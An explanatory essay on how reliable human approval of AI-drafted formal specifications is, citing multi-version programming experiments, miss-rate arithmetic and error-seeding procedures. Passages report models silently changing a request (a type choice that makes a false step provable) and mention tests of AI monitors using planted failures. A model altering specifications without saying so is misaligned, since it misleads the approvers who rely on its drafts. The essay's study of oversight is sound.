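The most thorough option is for a person to write a complete specification without seeing the draft. A solver then looks for an input and output that one version accepts and the other rejects. If the person used `<==>` and the draft uses `==>`, the solver might return the lists [1, 2] and [2, 3] with an empty result. The approver can judge that case without reading either formula. This comparison can produce a useful case even when all the model's drafts share an error.

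This idea is older than language models. In a nuclear safety project, Ramamoorthy and colleagues had two independent specifications written in a formal language and used mathematical methods to find inconsistencies between them before anyone wrote the programs. They corrected the faults this exposed.

The main drawback is that the approver has to write a specification. Experts needed several person-weeks, including reviews, to write specifications for the 164 HumanEval exercises, or very roughly an hour for each short function. A solver may also be unable to determine whether two complicated specifications agree.

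A model can write the second version much more cheaply. Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026) reports that people have begun experimenting with generating many versions of a program. But two machine drafts may agree only because both contain the same misreading, as with nine of the errors Wang and colleagues found.

#### Why independent authors make the same mistakes

People who work separately also make the same mistakes. Knight and Leveson (1986), in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, tested this at two American universities. At the time, engineers hoped to make critical software more reliable by having several teams write the same program and using the majority result. They assumed that the versions would fail independently, so if each of two versions failed on one input in 1,000, both would fail together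 on only one in a million.

Knight and Leveson had 27 students each write a program that decides from radar data whether to launch a missile interceptor. The students all worked from the same requirements document, which an earlier project had tested and corrected, and were told not to discuss the work with one another. They spent an average of about 48 hours reading, designing and debugging. Each program had to pass 200 random tests before it was accepted. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 programs on a million further tests and compared the results with those of a carefully checked reference program.

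Six of the programs never failed, and 23 gave the right results on more than 99.9% of the tests. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 of the million tests. If the programs had failed independently at the same rates, there would have been only about 126 such cases. On two tests, eight programs failed at once.

Programs from different universities also failed on the same tests. One program from Virginia failed on 323 tests, and one from California failed on all 323. Someone comparing their outputs would have noticed the Virginia program's errors only where the two programs gave different wrong answers.

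Some of the shared mistakes were missing cases. The program had to determine whether three points lie on a straight line. They do if the angle at one of the points is 0 degrees, with the other two on the same side of it, or 180 degrees, with the other two on opposite sides. More than one student checked only for 0. Four students compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, and rounding gave wrong results in borderline cases. Knight and Leveson attributed these faults to gaps in the students' understanding of geometry and numerical methods rather than to unclear requirements.

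The experiment concerned programs, so it does not show how often two specifications would share an error. But specifying that three points lie on a line takes the same knowledge as programming a test for it. A language model may also share people's misconceptions, because it learned from their writing. Agreement between a person's specification and a model's draft is therefore weaker evidence of correctness than their separate error rates suggest.

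Comparing independently written versions is still worthwhile because it can expose faults that affect only one program, as about half of those in the experiment did. Superficial differences between the writers add little to the benefit. Knight and Leveson mention an earlier project in which one person wrote specifications in three languages, so only the notation was independent. Brilliant, Knight and Leveson (1990) later concluded that minor differences in the development environment would not greatly reduce the faults that cause programs to fail together.

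Hardware engineers look for causes that could make all their backup systems fail at once, rather than relying on chance to make the systems different. Knight and Leveson suggest that software may need similar methods. For a specification, the requester and a subject expert could decide what should happen for the inputs most likely to cause trouble, such as empty lists, equal values, exact limits and missing data. They should do this before anyone sees the draft, and the expert should be someone who did not write the request.

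## What an approval is worth as assurance

A person who writes a specification brings intent that does not come from the model, has to make decisions about edge cases, and can explain the result. Approval can keep some of these benefits if the approver does more than read the draft. The amount of assurance it then gives depends on how often approvers accept correct drafts and how often they accept incorrect ones, both of which a team can measure.

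### Intent from outside the model

When a model doesn't know what a requester wants, it tends to write what people usually want. *The proof is in the spec* (Tolmach and Klaus, 2026) describes a test in which researchers asked Claude to specify how the database Etcd implements Raft, a method for keeping several computers in agreement. Claude returned essentially the specification in the original Raft paper's appendix, which passed every check but had little to do with Etcd. SIGOPS, a society of operating-systems researchers, reports that the leading models' specifications of real systems had nearly perfect syntax but averaged only about 46% for conformance to the systems' behaviour.

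Models may also correct a request without reporting the change. In another of Tolmach and Klaus's examples, researchers gave a model a deliberately false step, "3^x = 5, so 3^(x+2) = 51", where the right answer is 45. The model's formal version declared x to be a natural number. No natural number satisfies 3^x = 5, so the premise is never true and the false conclusion becomes provable. A human author would have had to choose a type for x, but an approver can easily overlook the model's choice.

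An approver can check a draft against the requester's intent only if they know what the software should do before reading the draft. Expected outputs or a short list of properties, written in advance, are enough. Someone who learns from the draft what the software should do can judge whether that seems reasonable, but not whether it is what the requester wanted.

### Decisions about edge cases

Tolmach and Klaus give the example of a queue that several processes use at once. Before anyone can prove anything about it, somebody has to decide which property matters, such as memory safety or first-in, first-out order. That person must also decide whether a request for memory can fail and which operations happen in a single step.

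Many practitioners think that people find out what they want by deciding what a specification should allow. *Specifications Don't Exist*, an essay from Galois, a company that sells formal verification, reports that when staff ask clients whether a specification should allow some behaviour, a typical answer is that the client hasn't thought about that situation. The essay calls it a cliché of the field that writing the specification uncovers most of the bugs. *It Takes a Village* (2025), on network protocols, and *Trust the Spec, Not the Code* (2026), a case study in online banking, also report that formalizing exposes gaps and design flaws. All three come from people who favour formal methods, and they offer experience rather than a controlled comparison.

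Lahiri and the makers of PDD Kit think people can settle what they intend with much less effort. Lahiri wants tools to get as many correct specifications as possible out of each question they ask the user, as TiCoder tries to do. Lavaee and colleagues point out that agents can now help people write the formal text. The difficulty of writing specifications by hand is a strong argument for this view. *Trust the Spec, Not the Code* points out that few engineers can write or even read specifications in the older notations, so for many teams the alternative to approving a draft is having no formal specification at all.

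The conversations at Galois partly support both sides. Clients discovered gaps in their intent by answering a consultant's questions, without writing a formula. PDD Kit's decision cards and TiCoder's tests work the same way. But the consultants found those questions by trying to formalize the system, and they worked out the consequences of each answer, warning clients when allowing one behaviour would also allow another. Software can do part of this by calculating what a draft permits, but not for cases that no draft mentions.

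An approver can therefore still make the decisions that somebody thinks to ask about. A checklist of awkward inputs may cover most of these decisions for a short function, but somebody who has tried to formalize a similar system should probably write the questions for the queue. Neither side has counted how many edge cases each method reveals.

### Someone who can explain the result

The closest evidence on whether approvers can explain a specification later comes from a study of code. In *The Comprehension Gap in LLM-Assisted Software Development* (Oertel, Klünder and Hebig, 2026), 35 students, academics and developers each wrote one short Java method alone, produced another with a chat model, and only read the task description for a third. The researchers then put errors into both of the participant's methods and into a prepared solution to the third task, and asked the participant to find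 them.

| | Written alone | Produced with a model | Never seen before |
|---|---|---|---|
| Errors found | 88.5% | 80.0% | 66.9% |
| Average time spent looking | 2 min 3 s | 2 min 33 s | 4 min 8 s |
| Share of found errors that participants put down to memory | 59.3% | 34.3% | – |

Some participants thought their own programming mistakes had shown them where to look. An approver who only reads a draft lacks that experience and is probably more like the people who had never seen the code. Even the participants who used a model had prompted it and revised the result until it passed the researchers' tests.

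The loss may still be worth accepting. Writing the method without the model took about ten minutes longer and saved half a minute when looking for errors. However, participants looked for the errors in the same session, in a single short method, and several said in interviews that they expected the gap to grow with the size of the task.

Authorship does not guarantee that a team can explain its specification either, because the author may leave. *A supposedly worthwhile contract I'll never do again* (2025), a specification consultant's account of a disappointing job, considers another consultant's practice of writing the specification with a member of the client's team, which requires the client to give up some of its developers' time. A team that relies on approval could similarly have the approver work through the draft with someone who knows the notation. To check whether the approver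 still understands the specification a month later, the team could ask which of several new outputs it accepts.

### How many approved drafts are wrong

Suppose that 20% of drafts are wrong. Approvers accept 73.9% of right drafts and 51.0% of wrong ones, as programmers did in the experiment by Kaufman and Murali. Of 1,000 drafts, they would accept 591 of the 800 right ones and 102 of the 200 wrong ones. So 102 of the 693 approved drafts, or 14.7%, would be wrong.

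For the general formula, let q be the share of drafts that are wrong, a the share of right drafts that approvers accept, and m the miss rate:

```
share of approved drafts that are wrong = q·m / (q·m + (1 − q)·a)
```

The effect of an approval is easier to see in odds, the number of wrong drafts for each right one:

```
odds after approval = odds before approval × m/a
```

In the example, the odds that a draft is wrong are 200 to 800, or 0.25, before approval. The ratio m/a is 0.510/0.739, or 0.69, so approval lowers the odds by 31%. If approvers accepted right and wrong drafts equally often, the ratio would be 1 and approval would provide no evidence. A reviewer who accepts 90% of right drafts and 10% of wrong ones has a ratio of 1/9, so the share of wrong drafts falls from 20% before approval to 2.7% among approved drafts.

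The formula needs both the miss rate and the false-alarm rate, because a reviewer can miss fewer errors just by rejecting more drafts. In *EduPanel* (2026), a study of AI judges that rate teaching videos, experts caught 44% of the errors planted in the AI's output and raised false alarms on 10% of the correct output. With those rates, 13.5% of approved drafts would be wrong. The experts missed slightly more errors than the programmers did but rejected far less correct work, so their approval would be worth slightly more.

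None of these percentages predicts a particular team's results. The 20% is only an example, and the programmers' miss rate covers only unsound postconditions for short functions. Their miss rate for incomplete specifications could be quite different.

Machine checks can matter more than the approver. By the estimate given earlier, the back-translation tool claimcheck would reduce the share of wrong drafts from 20% to about 1.4%. An approver with the programmers' rates would then reduce it only to about 0.9%. The approver may help even less than this, since errors that get past a machine check may also be harder for people to see.

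### The break-even with a human author

Approval gives as much assurance as authorship when the share of wrong specifications among approved drafts equals the author's error rate. For drafts that are wrong 20% of the time, the break-even is an author who is wrong 14.7% of the time, or 2.7% with the more accurate reviewer. The formula also works in the other direction. If e is the author's error rate, approval is at least as good when:

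```
q/(1 − q) ≤ e/(1 − e) × a/m
```

| Author's error rate | Highest draft error rate, programmers' acceptance rates | Highest draft error rate, reviewer with 90% and 10% |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 7.1% | 32.1% |
| 10% | 13.9% | 50.0% |
| 20% | 26.6% | 69.2% |

So with the programmers' rates, a model has to be almost as reliable as the author it replaces. With the better reviewer, half of the model's drafts could be wrong and the approved ones would still be as reliable as specifications written by an author who errs 10% of the time.

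This comparison assumes that nobody reviews the author's work. If a colleague reviews it as accurately as the approver reviews drafts, the factor a/m drops out, and the model's drafts have to be as reliable as the author's.

Most teams don't know their authors' error rate, and it may be high. The audit of the CLEVER benchmark found arguable errors in half of its human-written specifications. A team can estimate the rate by checking a sample of its authors' specifications with the same tests and reviews it uses for model drafts.

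Rejected drafts don't change the break-even if an author rewrites them, because the rewritten specifications have the author's error rate. But rewriting them adds work. In the example, approvers reject 307 of the 1,000 drafts, and 209 of those were correct.

### What a second approver adds

PDD Kit requires two people to approve each draft. If both have the programmers' rates and make their mistakes independently, they will both accept 26.0% of wrong drafts and 54.6% of right ones. Requiring both approvals lowers the share of approved drafts that are wrong from 14.7% to 10.6%, but the requirement also blocks nearly half of the right drafts. Matching the single accurate reviewer would take six such approvers, who would all accept only 16% of right drafts.

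Real approvers are unlikely to make mistakes independently, even if they never speak to each other, because some errors are hard for everyone to spot. In Kaufman and Murali's experiment, the share of people who recognised a wrong postcondition ranged from 10% to 82% across the functions they listed. Knight and Leveson's programmers gave surprisingly similar answers when asked which parts of their task had been hardest.

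Suppose two approvers each accept 82% of the harder half of the wrong drafts and 20% of the easier half. Each still accepts 51% overall. If they judge independently within each half, both accept 67% of the harder half and 4% of the easier half, which averages 35.6%. The figure would be 26.0% if all the wrong drafts were equally hard.

| Who must approve | Right drafts accepted | Wrong drafts accepted | Approved drafts that are wrong |
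|---|---|---|---|
| One programmer | 73.9% | 51.0% | 14.7% |
| Two, fully independent | 54.6% | 26.0% | 10.6% |
| Two, with half of the wrong drafts hard for both | 54.6% | 35.6% | 14.0% |
| Two who always agree | 73.9% | 51.0% | 14.7% |
| One reviewer with 90% and 10% | 90.0% | 10.0% | 2.7% |

In the third case, the second approver adds almost nothing but extra rejections. The result is somewhat better if correct drafts also vary in difficulty, because the two approvers together then reject fewer of them.

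Sharing a job can also make people try less hard. In *Redundant Automation Monitoring* (2018), people who checked an automated system with a partner and expected feedback only on the team's performance found 25% fewer failures than people working alone. The combined results of a pair were no better than one person's. When people expected individual feedback, they performed about as well as those working alone, and pairs did better than one person.

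Cymek (2024), in *Effects of blinded and nonblinded sequential human redundancy on inspection effort*, had people search images for rare targets, either alone or in pairs, with one person inspecting after the other. When the second person couldn't see the first one's marks, pairs found 71% of the targets, while people working alone found 40%. When second inspectors could see the marks, they spent less time on each image than first inspectors did, but pairs still found about two-thirds of the targets in the part of the experiment that allowed a comparison. Hiding the first approver's verdict from the second takes little effort and removes one source of shared mistakes, although these experiments found no clear benefit.

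### Measuring the miss rate with seeded errors

A team can replace the borrowed rates with its own by putting known errors into drafts and counting how many its approvers accept. Cymek describes a similar practice at airports, where X-ray systems insert pictures of fake threats into baggage images so that screeners get better at detecting the rare real ones. Software companies seem to do less of this. According to *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026), Apollo Research has planted failures in records of AI agents' work to test the automatic monitors at Anthropic and OpenAI, but nobody has run or published a comparable test of the human reviewers who come after the monitors.

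The procedure for specifications could be:

1. Collect drafts that the requester has carefully confirmed as right.
2. Put one error into some of them and leave the others unchanged.
3. Run the usual machine checks and discard any seeded draft that fails, since approvers would never see it.
4. Have someone who is not an approver find an input and output that show the error. Without such a case, the altered draft may be an acceptable reading of the request.
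5. Mix all these drafts with the ordinary ones.
6. Withdraw each seeded draft automatically after the verdict, so that the error can't reach the product.
7. Calculate how many seeded drafts and how many unchanged ones the approvers accepted.

If approvers reject an unchanged draft, somebody should look at their reasons before counting the rejection as a false alarm, because they may have found a real error.

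#### How many are needed

Suppose approvers accept 20 of 100 seeded drafts. The estimated miss rate is 20%, with a 95% confidence interval from 13% to 29%. Smaller samples leave much more doubt:

| Seeded drafts | Accepted | 95% interval for the miss rate |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 4 | 8% to 42% |
| 100 | 20 | 13% to 29% |
| 400 | 80 | 16% to 24% |

About 100 seeded drafts is a reasonable target for most teams, because it gives a margin of about 10 percentage points or less, whatever the true rate. Halving the margin requires four times as many drafts. If the approvers also accept 90% of correct drafts, and 20% of all drafts are wrong, the interval from 100 seeded drafts implies that between 3.6% and 7.4% of approved drafts are wrong. This range is narrow enough to compare with an author who errs 10% of the time.

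A perfect score on a small test is weak evidence that approvers catch errors reliably. Approvers who catch all 30 seeded errors could still have a true miss rate of nearly 10%.

Each of the 100 judgements should concern a different draft. Showing 20 drafts to five people each also produces 100 judgements, but people tend to miss the same errors. If the correlation between two people's answers on the same draft is 0.3, those 100 judgements provide only about as much information as 45 independent ones. At the speed of Kaufman and Murali's participants, judging 100 seeded and 100 unchanged drafts would take a team about six hours in total, or more if the specifications were longer.

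#### Which errors to seed

The best seeded errors are ones that the team has found in its own model's drafts. Until it has enough of those, it can copy faults that models are known to make:

- A missing clause, or `==>` where `<==>` belongs.
- A missing limit on the input.
- A requirement nobody asked for, such as increasing order.
- A precondition that no input can meet, as in the example with 3^x = 5.
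- A property that cannot fail because it repeats a definition.
- A small slip, such as a number that is off by one or a reversed condition. Oertel and colleagues used both.

*LLMs are bad at vibing specifications*, an essay from March 2026, gives an example of a property that cannot fail. A model defined a rule that a system may import a file if the file is signed or the policy allows unsigned files. The model then added a check that the system may import signed files, which follows directly from the definition. The essay reports this kind of fault in almost every specification written by AI, though newer models may produce it less often.

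The mix of planted errors should include many omissions. *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?* (2026) tested AI reviewers on 100 errors planted in ten research papers, and all the reviewers struggled with errors of omission. It also warns that planted errors may not resemble natural ones.

A team should calculate a miss rate for each kind of error and weight it by how often the model makes that error. Suppose approvers miss 10% of wrong symbols and 60% of missing clauses. If the two errors are equally common, the overall miss rate is 35%. If three-quarters of the model's errors are missing clauses and the rest are wrong symbols, it is 47.5%. Each separate rate is based on fewer drafts than the combined rate, so its interval is wider.

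#### How to keep approvers blind

Approvers should know that the team seeds errors, but not which drafts contain them or how many there are. Oertel and colleagues hid the purpose of their study until participants had finished programming, which kept them from studying the code unusually closely. They also varied the number of errors between programs so that participants couldn't stop after reaching an expected total. A workplace can't hide the purpose of seeding for long, but it can vary the number of errors. Seeded drafts should arrive through the same tool as the others, with the same layout and kind of explanation, and whoever prepares them should not review.

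Approvers who see a seeded error in every fifth draft may be more alert than those who meet a real one in every fiftieth. Cymek cites earlier findings that people miss more targets when targets are rare. Similarly, in *Counting the Bandages* (2026), an AI model that reviewed financial figures checked more of them when researchers told it that errors were more common. If seeding does make approvers more alert, the measured miss rate holds only while the seeding continues. Seeding a few drafts every week, as airports do with fake threats, is therefore better than a single large test, and it lets the team give each approver individual feedback.

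### What a sign-off record should contain

An approval is useful to other people only if they can see what the approver checked. Keles (2026), in *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable*, argues that people should stop calling software "formally verified" and instead name the properties proved about it. Every such claim should come with a list of what is proven, what is not and what people have to trust. PDD Kit's receipts already do part of this.

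A record for the common-elements function might look like this, with invented figures:

| Entry | Example |
|---|---|
| Request | "Return the elements that occur in both lists, each once" |
| Decisions | The requester allowed any order and empty lists, before seeing the draft |
| Specification | The exact Dafny text and its version number |
| Source of the draft | The model and its version, which saw the request but not the code |
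| Machine checks | The draft accepted 12 outputs that the requester wrote and rejected 40 altered ones |
| Proved | The code meets both postconditions for all inputs |
| Not proved | How long the program takes to run |
| Trusted | The Dafny verifier and the compiler |
| Approvers | Two named people, who judged examples separately and then read the formula |
| Approvers' accuracy | They accepted 20 of 100 seeded drafts and 90 of 100 right ones, in a test with a date |
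| Contact | A named person who can explain the specification |

The entry on the draft's source should also state whether the same model wrote the code, the tests or the expected outputs, since a single misreading could then affect all of them. If the proof is about a model of the program rather than the program itself, the record should explain what connects the two. Tolmach and Klaus warn that an AI-written model can leave out an error path without affecting the proof.

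The entry on trusted software can be short for some tools. In Lorica's (2026) interview, *When AI Writes the Code, Who Proves It Works?*, Lean's creator, Leo de Moura, explains that trusting a Lean proof means trusting only the small part of the system that checks it, and that people can run the same proof through other checkers. Those checkers can confirm the "proved" entry, but the requester's decisions and the approvers' accuracy need separate evidence. A change to the request or the specification calls for a new approval.
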